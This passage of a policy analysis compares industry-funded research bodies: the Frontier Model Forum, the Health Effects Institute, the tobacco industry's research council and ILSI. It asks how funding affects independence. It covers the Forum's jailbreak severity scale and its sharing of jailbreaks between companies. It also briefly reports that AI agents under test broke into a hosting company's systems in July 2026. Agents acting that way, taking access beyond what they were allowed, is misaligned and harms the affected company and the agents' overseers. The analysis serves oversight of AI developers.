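The developer itself makes the important judgements in this procedure. It can set a high threshold, test the model half-heartedly, or decide that modest safeguards are enough. The Forum acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for cyber risk is difficult. Its reports narrow the choices by giving companies common terms and examples, so other companies would at least notice an unusually lax threshold.

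These reports mostly record what developers already do. The Frontier Model Forum's home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, describes the report on capability assessments as "a snapshot of current practices". The advice is probably workable, because engineers have tried it. But this approach also limits how demanding the advice can be, since a survey of the six companies' practices is unlikely to recommend a precaution they all neglect.

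Members had an even more direct interest in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out the Forum's scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Assessors score how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily people can use it, and how easily they can discover it, and the combined score places it in a tier. Without a shared scale, companies might rate the same jailbreak differently, or fix a minor one while a serious one still works.

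Security experts at the member companies put the scale together, according to Anthropic's head of public affairs. Anthropic had already drafted a severity scale with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access to advanced cyber capabilities, and the Forum's version may be based on that draft. The Forum has invited comments from outsiders until 21 December 2026 and will review them "in consultation with our members", so the companies will help decide which changes to accept.

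A lenient scale would benefit the companies by making breaches of their own safeguards look less serious. The Forum plans a useful check of whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings track real differences in risk. Agreement between assessors would show that the scale is consistent, but the ratings could still all be too low. Independent researchers who find jailbreaks could test for that by comparing the ratings with what attackers manage to do.

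### Whether anyone has adopted the texts

The Forum claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, a month before the Forum had a director, so the Forum did not originate them. It more likely spread a common vocabulary and supplied detail. All six members now have a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum cannot take all the credit, because developers had promised to publish such frameworks in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in 2024.

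There is no clear case of a government adopting a Forum text. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which is the Forum's term, but the shared wording does not show that legislators drew on its reports. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosts the Forum's slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, but this may be only because somebody presented them there.

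INCITS, a US committee that writes information technology standards, is developing a standard that may prove more important, called *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. Meserole told Congress that the project is part of the effort to standardise frontier frameworks and that the Forum contributes to standards work, but he did not say that the draft uses the Forum's wording. If it does, practice agreed among six companies would face scrutiny from people those companies did not choose. Meanwhile, three frontier developers have begun planning their own standards authority.

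### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports independent research on AI safety and security through the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and four philanthropic donors set up in October 2023. The donors were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the grantmakers Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page puts the fund's total at more than $10 million, and the annual report puts it at $12 million.

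The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, as the fund's first administrator. A committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers advised it. The companies therefore had a say in which projects were funded, but did not hand out the money themselves. In the first round, Meridian awarded $4 million to 12 recipients for biosafety tests, methods of assessing dangerous capabilities, and work on detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

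One of the Fund's grantees, the research group SecureBio, developed the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can help somebody work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment with viruses, which is harder to learn from a textbook than the basic facts. SecureBio reported in 2025 that a leading OpenAI model outscored most of the expert virologists it was compared with. OpenAI had helped to pay for the research, so industry money did not prevent a finding that raised concerns about a funder's product, though a single example cannot show that the Fund was free of influence.

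Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with attacks using bacteria. At the end of 2025 it had not released them, because they first had to be reviewed to determine whether they were too dangerous to publish.

In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum took over the Fund. That November, the Forum awarded a second round of more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a "rigorous review process" that selected them from over 100 proposals. The two rounds total at least $9.2 million, so less than $3 million can remain, even on the higher estimate of the Fund's size. The Forum intends to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles.

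The change of administrator matters more than the sums involved. Researchers who want a grant now apply to an association whose directors all come from companies that build the models under study. The Forum may well choose recipients as fairly as Meridian did, but its fairness is harder to trust without an outside administrator. It could restore much of that protection by giving another outside body the final say over grants.

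### Sharing warnings between rivals

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data; threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and capabilities of concern, such as skill in making weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members.

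The agreement took about a year to prepare. Competitors who exchange confidential information can break antitrust law, so the members' experts and lawyers first had to settle what the companies could safely tell each other. Meanwhile, the Forum tested information sharing with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI reported on malicious users, the Forum helped them notify researchers at the other companies.

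Nearly a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update did not say how many warnings the companies had exchanged, how quickly they arrived, or whether every member had contributed.

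A private channel like this can do things that the Partnership on AI cannot. Developers see many attacks on their models that nobody else sees, and a technique that works against one model may well work against another. Publishing the technique before the weakness is fixed would help attackers. A company will also speak more freely to a rival bound by the same agreement than to a campaign group that might criticise it in public. Excluding outsiders may therefore be necessary for sharing this kind of information.

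But the founders wanted a wider channel through which companies, governments and other interested parties would exchange information about risks. In February 2026 the Forum still only planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to build channels to governments as needed. Several members do report to the US government through separate arrangements. These may serve officials well enough, but each company chooses what to tell them, and nobody at the Forum is responsible for correcting any misleading impression this gives them.

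### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Forum had published an issue brief on agent security the month before. As Meserole described it to Congress, an agent has four layers: the model, the software built around it, the environment in which it runs, and the outside tools it can use. The first two can fail unpredictably, so developers should impose firm limits on the environment and the tools to contain the damage. He also suggested that in riskier uses no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

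This advice was relevant to the attack, but the Forum does not inspect its members, so it could not ensure that OpenAI followed it. The information-sharing agreement allowed but did not require OpenAI to warn the other members, because autonomous behaviour and offensive cyberattacks both count as capabilities of concern. Any warning would have been confidential, so the public cannot judge how well the agreement worked. The detailed public accounts came from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that examined the attack.

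In an issue brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, a formal process of notification. Its slides add that a company typically sends a report to an authority within a set period after the event. Incident response is separate from both and involves containing the damage and recovering from it. The Forum's agreement covers only information sharing, so a public account of an incident might have to come from somewhere else. The distinction is reasonable, but it means a company can take a full part in the Forum without having to report a serious accident to anyone.

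### Whether it answers to anyone outside industry

The Forum meets some of Guston's criteria for a boundary organisation. Its jailbreak scale could serve as a boundary object, since companies could use it to decide what to fix first and governments to decide what to worry about. Outside experts attend some working groups, and the staff mediate. The Forum does not meet his third criterion, accountability to both sides. Its members pay the fees, appoint the directors and help to decide which public comments to accept, while governments, academics and campaigners can attend a meeting or send an email.

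One could reply that the boundary lies between the companies themselves, which compete for customers and staff and have secrets to protect from one another. Under O'Mahony and Bechky's broader definition, a boundary organisation helps opposed parties collaborate while preserving their separate interests, and the Forum fits this quite well. Its lawyers and staff let Google tell OpenAI about a weakness without giving away a commercial advantage. The members have good reason to trust it with that narrow task, and a failure would harm them as well as the public.

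The same reasoning does not apply to standards. All six companies gain from learning about an attack, but they might also all prefer a threshold that none of their models has reached, or a disclosure rule that lets them keep poor results private. The Forum has not publicly found a member in breach of its conditions, and it has no known penalty for a breach. Its advice on safe practice may be good, but outsiders have no more reason to treat it as neutral than the advice of any competent trade association.

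A government could still become a second principal, because the Forum needs legal guidance that only governments can give. Meserole asked Congress to clarify what competitors may share under antitrust and export control law, and when information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public. Officials could attach conditions to that guidance, such as a regular confidential briefing on what members have shared, or a public count of the warnings and of the companies that sent them.

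## Health Effects Institute: government and vehicle makers pay together

The Health Effects Institute is a non-profit organisation in Boston that pays for research on air pollution and health and checks the results. Here a government is already the second principal. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle exhaust, set up the Institute in 1980 with the makers of cars, trucks and engines. Each side has usually supplied half of the Institute's core budget.

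### Why two opponents founded it together

In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The EPA and the industry were on bad terms, and neither believed the other's studies. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls the result "dueling, defensive science" that did not improve understanding. Greenbaum was the Institute's president when he wrote this, so he had an interest in the subject, but his account explains why both sides gave up some control. Companies could do little with a reassuring study if the regulator assumed it was biased, and the regulator could expect companies to attack any finding of danger. In 1978 and 1979 the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a way to produce research that both sides would accept.

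Archibald Cox, the Institute's first chair, served until 2001. He was the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had dismissed for refusing to drop his demand for the White House tapes, which made him a good choice for a body that had to resist pressure from its funders. Congress still wanted an outside check. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the congressional audit office, examined the Institute's structure, the credibility of its research and whether it had reduced disputes between government and vehicle makers.

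### How the payers are kept away from the results

Twenty-four companies helped fund the institute in 1986, and 28 did in 2000. Health Effects Institute (2025) lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors of its research programme, including Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen's American subsidiary. It does not give the amount each one pays or a rule for dividing the industry's half. This omission matters because a company whose contribution followed a fixed formula, such as its share of sales, would find it harder to pay less after a report it disliked.

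HEI's funding and research plan come up for renewal together every five years. The EPA awarded $25 million in 2011, according to Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011), and the same sum for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). A five-year award gives the staff some protection if a single study angers a funder.

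Neither funder has a seat on the board. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must both approve the directors, so each side can block a candidate who seems too close to the other. Most of the 11 directors in the 2025 report are senior or retired academics, and the chair, Richard Meserve, once headed the US nuclear regulator. Judging by their listed affiliations, none works for the EPA or a vehicle maker. The Frontier Model Forum's members, by contrast, each appoint a director.

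The board then appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition, and a separate Review Committee examines the results. This division matters because people who chose a study have a reason to think it succeeded.

Sponsors have a say in which subjects the Institute studies. Although the Institute claimed "complete autonomy" over its priorities in 2000, Greenbaum describes "sponsor input into priorities" through the five-year plan, but no sponsor involvement in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. The government or the vehicle makers could therefore try to keep an awkward subject out of the plan. The other side would presumably notice, and might want the subject studied because it was awkward for them.

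The Institute publishes every result, including negative ones, with a commentary by the Review Committee. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give the Institute a full report of every analysis they performed. These rules prevent researchers from dropping analyses that found nothing and sponsors from suppressing those that found harm.

An adverse finding carries no penalty. The Institute makes no policy recommendations because, Greenbaum explains, the board feared readers would see later results as a defence of positions it had already taken. The Institute has published findings that its sponsors would not have chosen. In 2010, when vehicle makers provided half its funding, it reported strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse. One of its 2025 studies found that national exhaust rules had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, but that local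 measures against congestion seemed to have made little difference.

### What industry disputed about fine particles

The Institute faced its hardest test over two studies of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s. The death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study using American Cancer Society data covered 552,138 adults in 154 cities. In the 50 cities with fine-particle measurements, the difference was 17 per cent.

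In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set a new national standard for fine particles. Critics said the link might be false or exaggerated, because people in dirtier cities might also smoke more or exercise less, and the researchers might not have fully allowed for this. The pollution measurements covered one to nine years, a short period for judging the effects of lifetime exposure. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted the raw data so that other analysts could check the findings.

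Harvard and the Cancer Society could not simply release the data, because they had promised participants confidentiality and the files held medical histories, smoking habits, jobs and causes of death. The researchers also had agreements with the National Death Index, and some people argued that the researchers had intellectual property rights in the data. But some critics insisted that the public should see any data that federal money had helped produce.

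In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked the Institute to organise an independent reanalysis and offered it access to the data. The Cancer Society later made the same request. Both sides in the dispute already knew and funded the Institute, which is probably why it could take on the job.

### How the Institute chose the reanalysis team

The board appointed a panel of nine experts to supervise the work. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) records that the board excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies but did not automatically reject people who had spoken publicly about the new standard. Suresh Moolgavkar, a published critic of the evidence, joined the panel. Another critic, Frederick Lipfert, sat on an advisory board with people from General Motors, Mobil, the EPA, the car workers' union and the American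 Lung Association. The advisers commented on the questions and the early progress but did not run the analysis. Critics who had helped to choose the tests would have found it harder to reject those tests after seeing the results.

Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied. The panel identified the best qualified, then checked them for conflicts of interest: whether they had done research meant to support a position on the standard, had close ties to the original researchers, or had written any part of the EPA's scientific review. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

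In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement about the data. The reanalysis team would work in a secure computing facility, show the original data to nobody else without the original researchers' written consent, and return or destroy its copies at the end. It would publish all its methods and results. The original researchers would answer questions and could publish a reply, but would take no part in the new analysis. A similar agreement could let outsiders check a frontier developer's confidential test results without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

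### What the team found

The team began with an audit of each study, in which auditors compared a random sample of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates with the computer files. They found several mistakes. Programming errors in the Cancer Society study had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. Putting them back slightly raised the estimated risks. In the Six Cities study, a programming error had lost about 1 per cent of the follow-up time, mostly in two of the cleaner cities, but this did not materially affect the result.

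The air measurements were harder to check. The original database for the Six Cities measurements no longer existed, so the auditors could confirm the published averages only in general terms. There were no raw measurements for the Cancer Society study, so the auditors built their own set from EPA databases and got essentially the same results.

It then repeated the original calculations and tried different ones. The table compares death rates from all causes in the most and least polluted cities. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference, and 1.26 means the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted cities. The 95 per cent confidence interval, in brackets, is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

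| Study | Original estimate | Reanalysis with the original model | Reanalysis with the extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 1.26 (1.08–1.46) | 1.29 (1.11–1.50) | 1.28 (1.09–1.49) |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) | 1.18 (1.10–1.27) | 1.18 (1.09–1.26) |

The extended model accounted for more differences between people than the original. The team also scored participants' jobs from 0 to 6 for dirtiness, in case people in polluted cities were dying from what they breathed at work. This had almost no effect on the link between pollution and deaths from all causes.

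Other tests gave weaker or less consistent results. In the Cancer Society study, the relative risk was 1.35 for people who had not finished high school and 1.06 (with an interval that included 1) for those who had studied beyond it. Pollution had fallen during the Six Cities study, and allowing for this lowered the team's estimate from 1.32 to 1.16 (1.02–1.32). The link with fine particles also weakened when the team included sulphur dioxide, another product of burning fuel. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the extra deaths.

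The sulphur dioxide result gave the critics some support, since a rule aimed only at fine particles might miss part of the cause. But the main finding held up in nearly every test the team could devise. The Institute's reviewers added that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths. A reanalysis cannot remove that limit, because it uses the same people and mostly the same records.

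### How regulators, industry and courts used it

The Institute timed the work to inform the EPA's next review of the standard, and in 2006 the agency tightened the daily limit. The Institute also paid for a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society participants. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reports that the follow-up confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much more common than researchers had thought.

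The vehicle makers kept paying, which is good evidence that the arrangement could withstand an unwelcome result. However, the standard also threatened other industries, and power companies may have had more to lose. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes the findings as costly for the operators of fossil-fuel power plants, and recounts how Congress and even the EPA scrutinised the Six Cities study as "secret science". The reanalysis did not end that complaint, because critics who insist on seeing the raw data themselves will not be satisfied by a third party's review, however trustworthy.

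The reanalysis was less useful in court. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the 1997 standard against a challenge led by the American Trucking Associations and ruled that the EPA did not have to publish the data behind the studies it relied on. The court was reviewing a decision the EPA had made three years before the reanalysis appeared. The Institute's work probably did more to discourage later challenges to the science than to decide that case.

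### What German car makers did alone

In 2007, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen and the parts supplier Bosch founded the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector, known by its German initials, EUGT. It worked on a similar subject to the Health Effects Institute but had no public partner. In a statement reproduced in The Car Guide's *BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen on the Hot Seat for Diesel Emissions Testing*, Volkswagen said the companies had founded it as an "independent research institute". According to DW, the three car makers provided all its funding.

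In 2014 EUGT commissioned an American laboratory to expose ten monkeys to diesel exhaust in airtight chambers. The World Health Organization had classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer in 2012, and EUGT wanted evidence to defend diesel. The laboratory compared a recent Volkswagen Beetle with a 1999 Ford pick-up. GoAuto (2018), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the Beetle contained software that made it pollute less in a laboratory than on the road. The researchers, BMW and Daimler did not know this. Because of the software, the results would have been misleading even if the experiment had been conducted perfectly.

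The founders closed EUGT in June 2017, before the study was finished or published. The public learned of the study and of EUGT-funded tests on people in January 2018. Volkswagen's chief executive called the group's methods "unethical and repulsive" (Fortune, 2018), and the company suspended an executive. BMW denied influencing the design of the studies (Mother Jones, *German Automakers Funded Tests That Exposed Humans to Toxic Car Exhaust Pollutants*, 2018).

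Good research can involve exposing people to pollution. The Health Effects Institute funded a study in which nearly 90 older adults inhaled ozone, some of it at higher levels than they would normally breathe outdoors. EUGT's research differed in who controlled the question and the result. The companies behind EUGT wanted a particular answer, no opposing party shared control, and nobody had to publish an unfinished study. A regulator that shared the funding might not have discovered the software in the Beetle, but it would have had good reason to question an experiment meant to show that new diesels were clean.

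This comparison covers only two bodies, and Volkswagen's fraud makes EUGT an extreme case. But BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen also currently sponsor the Institute through their American businesses, so companies that behaved badly as the only funders of one body can evidently support another whose results they do not control.

### Facts and standards

The Institute's method works best on questions of fact. Its reanalysis could establish how strongly deaths rose with pollution in two sets of data, but the EPA still had to decide how many deaths to prevent and how much to make companies spend on cleaner air. The Institute refuses to recommend a policy, which keeps it out of the part of the argument where its sponsors' interests conflict most openly. An AI standards body cannot avoid that part, because any threshold it sets is partly a judgement about acceptable risk.

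Even the factual work did not settle whether pollution does much harm at low levels, which a regulator needs to know to set a limit. Depending on the method, the team found signs that risk rose steadily with concentration or signs that it did not. The Institute called for more analysis and later funded studies of low-level exposure covering 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans.

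The process was also slow, taking more than three years from Harvard's request to the published report. It depended on consent, because the Institute needed the data and had no power to demand it. A company could have prevented such a reanalysis by refusing access to its records.

### Whether the government kept paying

The arrangement also needs a government willing to pay. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for the Institute's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The agency's share of the combined total fell from 45 to 30 per cent. The industry figure may include money for other programmes, so funding for the main programme may have been more evenly split than these figures suggest.

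The EPA's total payments rose from $6.7 million to $7.4 million because its contracts for energy research more than doubled. But this money was for a different programme, which studies topics such as pollution near oil and gas wells, and it could not simply replace the missing core grants.

Part of the fall may be due to timing, since the previous core award dated from 2020 and grant income often declines as an award runs out. The Institute's balance sheet supports this explanation, showing $6.4 million in costs not yet billed to grants in June 2024 and none a year later. The 2025 report still lists the EPA as a sponsor and describes new studies due to start in 2026. It is not clear whether the agency has renewed its core support at the old level.

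The outlook for 2026 was poor. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had published its account of the partnership. The Senate spending committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill to protect the office's work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump EPA Cuts and Layoffs Rejected by Senate Spending Panel* (2025). Congress gave the agency $8.82 billion for the 2026 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). In March 2026, 86 organisations and individuals complained in *Please Prevent EPA from Reprogramming Appropriated Funds and Closing the Office* (2026) that the agency was trying to divert some of its science money to close the office. In June the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed cutting the agency's budget by a further 20 per cent.

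None of these decisions mentions the Institute, but its reserves are small. It spent $15.7 million in the year to June 2025, $2.5 million more than it received. Its remaining net assets of $5.9 million would cover about four and a half months of spending at that level, and sponsors have restricted the use of nearly two thirds of those assets.

Guston's argument that two opposed patrons keep a body honest assumes both still want the work done. An administration that wants fewer pollution rules may be as uninterested in new evidence of harm as the companies are. If the EPA stopped paying and the vehicle makers continued, the Institute could keep its committees and publication rules, but it would depend on industry money alone.

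## Council for Tobacco Research and International Life Sciences Institute: industry pays alone

American cigarette companies paid for the Council for Tobacco Research from 1954 to 1998, and food companies have paid for the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) since 1978. Both bodies sponsored scientific work on subjects that could damage their funders' sales. The Health Effects Institute also does this, but a regulator has usually supplied half its core budget. The Council and ILSI had no funder with opposing interests. A federal judge found that the Council had served a fifty-year fraud. Nobody has proved anything as serious about ILSI, so it is the closer comparison for a convenor in AI.

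### The promise of January 1954

Two American surgeons reported a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and a landmark paper confirmed it in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In December 1953 the heads of the largest cigarette companies met in New York and decided to respond together. Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* recounts that they hired Hill & Knowlton, already a highly influential public relations firm.

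PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* credits John Hill, who ran the firm, with the idea that the tobacco companies should create a research body and become a major sponsor of medical research. Hill persuaded their heads that they would gain more by supporting science than by shunning it. Paying for research made the companies look committed to finding the truth. It also implied that existing studies were inadequate, without anyone having to find a mistake in them.

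On 4 January 1954 the companies published an advertisement, the "Frank Statement", in newspapers across the country. They promised to safeguard smokers' health, to support disinterested research and to tell the public the results. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which was to keep this promise, became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. A press release that March assured the public that doctors and scientists independent of the industry would set its research policy.

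The promise was not absurd when the companies made it. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the judgment in the government's case against the companies, accepts that scientists had reached no consensus between 1953 and 1964, although the evidence against smoking was growing. She dates the consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. For its first ten years, the Committee could therefore call for more research without contradicting most scientists, which may help explain why respectable people agreed to work with it. But Kessler also found that during those years the companies recognised the growing evidence internally while jointly denying it in public.

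### Grants from scientists and grants from lawyers

The Council funded research in two ways. Most researchers applied for ordinary grants, and a board of outside scientists chose among the applications. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes the Council's assurance that these researchers had "complete scientific freedom". The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was an eminent cancer geneticist. An outsider who saw only this part of the Council would have thought it much like a medical charity.

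The "special projects" worked differently, because the companies' lawyers chose them. Kessler's judgment covers them under research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers, right after a section on developing witnesses. In its proposed findings, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended and administered projects, and it listed seven companies that had approved lawyers' recommendations. The department also cited a November 1965 letter in which a Yale professor asked the Council's lawyer for money to study data suggesting that cancers were no worse in smokers than in non-smokers.

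A lawyer defending a cigarette company needs studies that raise doubts and experts who will testify about them. A scientific board might well reject such a study as uninteresting or badly designed. The special projects bypassed the board but still carried the name of the Council, whose reputation rested on that board.

No outsider could make the companies keep paying, and none shared control of the Council. The scientific board chose the ordinary grants but had little power over anything else. Researchers with those grants could publish, but the companies did not have to publish research they commissioned elsewhere. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes the court's finding that different companies, at different times, "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research". If a researcher funded by the Council found that smoking caused disease, no company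 had to change a product or print a warning.

### How sound research could mislead

The ordinary grants may have been more useful to the companies than the special projects, which are easier to condemn. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes two internal remarks about the ordinary grants. In 1958 someone at the cigarette company Liggett & Myers wrote that the scientific board was supporting, "almost without exception", projects not directly related to smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the law firm Covington & Burling described most of the research as diffuse and basic, and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

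Suppose a scientist with such a grant does a sound study and correctly finds that lung cancer runs in families. This is compatible with smoking being a major cause of the disease, but a company can cite the finding whenever anyone blames cigarettes, to give the public another cause to think about. With enough of these grants, the literature fills up with other causes, while the sponsor's product receives comparatively little attention. Reviewers cannot correct this by checking each paper, since each paper may be sound.

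The companies then reasoned in a circle, citing the continuing research they paid for as a sign that scientists did not know whether smoking caused disease. In a press release of November 1963, the Tobacco Institute, their public relations and lobbying body, described a "crusade for research" and maintained that nobody had yet settled the matter. In December 1965, nearly two years after the Surgeon General's report, it still called this an "open question" and said the industry wanted the answer as soon as possible.

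Every organisation that funds research has to choose some subjects over others, and basic biology is a respectable choice. The scientists on the board may have sincerely thought that others were already studying cigarettes, or that heredity was the more interesting problem. The companies could therefore get much of what they wanted by choosing scientists who already preferred such subjects and leaving them alone. The programme was misleading because the companies had promised to study smoking and health, and they kept telling the public that this work was under way.

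The tobacco companies could also draw on an existing method. Sugar producers had set up a foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported their position. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. Experience in running an industry's research programme presumably mattered more to this transfer of methods than outright deceit did.

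### The judgment and the end of the Council

The US government sued the companies, the Council and the Tobacco Institute under a racketeering law in September 1999. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler issued an opinion with more than 4,000 findings of fact. In a later ruling in the same case, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016), she wrote that she had found the government proved its case by "overwhelming evidence". She called the research committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" that used the premise of independent research to deny the harms of smoking.

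The companies appealed, but in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009) the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that they had conspired for fifty years to deceive the public about the health effects and addictiveness of cigarettes. The judges narrowed some of Kessler's orders and dismissed those against the Council and the Tobacco Institute, because neither was still operating. The companies had agreed to dissolve both in a 1998 settlement with American states, as Expose Tobacco's *Historical attempts at agnogenesis from the tobacco industry were shut down* recounts.

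The Council had lasted 44 years, 34 of them after the Surgeon General's report. The tobacco companies kept funding it after its position became scientifically untenable, which suggests that they valued it for something other than its scientific standing. It closed only because the states had sued the companies and could demand its closure as part of a settlement.

### ILSI and its access to governments

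Alex Malaspina, a Coca-Cola executive, helped found ILSI and became its president. Its members are food, drink and chemical companies, which pay for its work. It has branches in many countries and presents itself as a place where scientists from companies, governments and universities can work on shared problems. Some of its trustees are academics, and its stated policy is not to lobby. The Frontier Model Forum has made a similar promise about lobbying but has no academics on its board.

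*The architecture of the state was transformed*, a study of food companies' political activity in Colombia, lists Coca-Cola, Nestlé, PepsiCo, Unilever and four other companies as members of ILSI's northern Andean branch in August 2019. The branch's board included one serving and one retired professor, along with employees of Nestlé and the Colombian food company Alpina. The branch worked with the health ministry and with university researchers. A newspaper investigation cited in the study found that ILSI did not always disclose its links to industry, and that some of the researchers took part in policymaking without mentioning those links.

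A health ministry has good reasons to work with a body like the International Life Sciences Institute, which brings together experts on how companies make food and experts on how it affects health. But an official may see a professor at a meeting and not realise that they are working with a branch funded by food companies. Naming the companies on every invitation and paper would be easy and would solve much of the problem.

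The policy against lobbying is hard to reconcile with Malaspina's account. In June 2015 he was alarmed by a report that Margaret Chan, then head of the World Health Organization (WHO), had linked sugary drinks to obesity and supported restrictions on them. *Public Meets Private* describes the emails he sent to Coca-Cola staff, academics and former ILSI officials. He suggested that a famous scientist visit Chan, and he recalled successfully lobbying earlier heads of the WHO while he was president of ILSI, sometimes with a future president of Coca-Cola. He may have exaggerated his influence, but he evidently saw the lobbying as part of his work as president and expected his readers to approve of it.

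*A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of Philip Morris and a research institute in Bangkok, lists ILSI among the seemingly independent organisations where the tobacco industry funded research. The industry wanted to obtain favourable findings and raise doubts about independent science, particularly on secondhand smoke. ILSI's reputation as a scientific body therefore had some value even to companies outside the food business.

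### China's obesity policy

The fullest study of ILSI's influence is Susan Greenhalgh's *Making China Safe for Coke*, published in the *BMJ* in 2019. Greenhalgh, an anthropologist at Harvard, interviewed Chinese obesity experts and examined the newsletters and other records of ILSI's China branch. The branch had its office inside the government's centre for disease control and had organised much of the country's early work on obesity. Greenhalgh found that its meetings and programmes increasingly emphasised exercise as Coca-Cola's influence within ILSI grew, and that national policy moved in the same direction.

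*Ultra-Processed Profits*, a later review of how food corporations influence policy, makes the stronger claim that ILSI successfully lobbied the Chinese government to reframe its obesity policy, which now treats lack of physical activity as the main cause and exercise as the main remedy. Public health organisations, by contrast, mostly regard obesity as a normal response to surroundings full of heavily marketed processed food, and want governments to regulate the companies that make it. The review adds that ILSI also seems to have influenced health policy in India.

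Exercise is good for people, so a campaign to promote it in schools can rest entirely on sound science. ILSI could influence officials without persuading anyone of a falsehood, by helping to make exercise the subject of the conferences. Officials who attended would come away with practical advice about exercise and much less about soft drinks. The Council had used the same kind of influence when it paid for research into other causes of cancer, but ILSI brought it much closer to the people who wrote the policy.

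Greenhalgh's evidence is stronger on who attended, who paid and what they discussed than on what would have happened without ILSI. Chinese officials may have had their own reasons to prefer exercise, since a school programme was uncontroversial and a tax on soft drinks would threaten a growing industry. Office jobs and cars were also making people less active. ILSI's branch shared a building with health officials, so it was well placed to encourage any existing preference, but its influence would be difficult to measure.

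In reply, ILSI conceded that it had not been perfect in its forty years and pointed to its commitment to scientific integrity. Integrity rules usually cover how researchers conduct and report a study. They would not have stopped the branch from choosing exercise as its subject, so ILSI could follow them and still leave Greenhalgh's main criticism unanswered.

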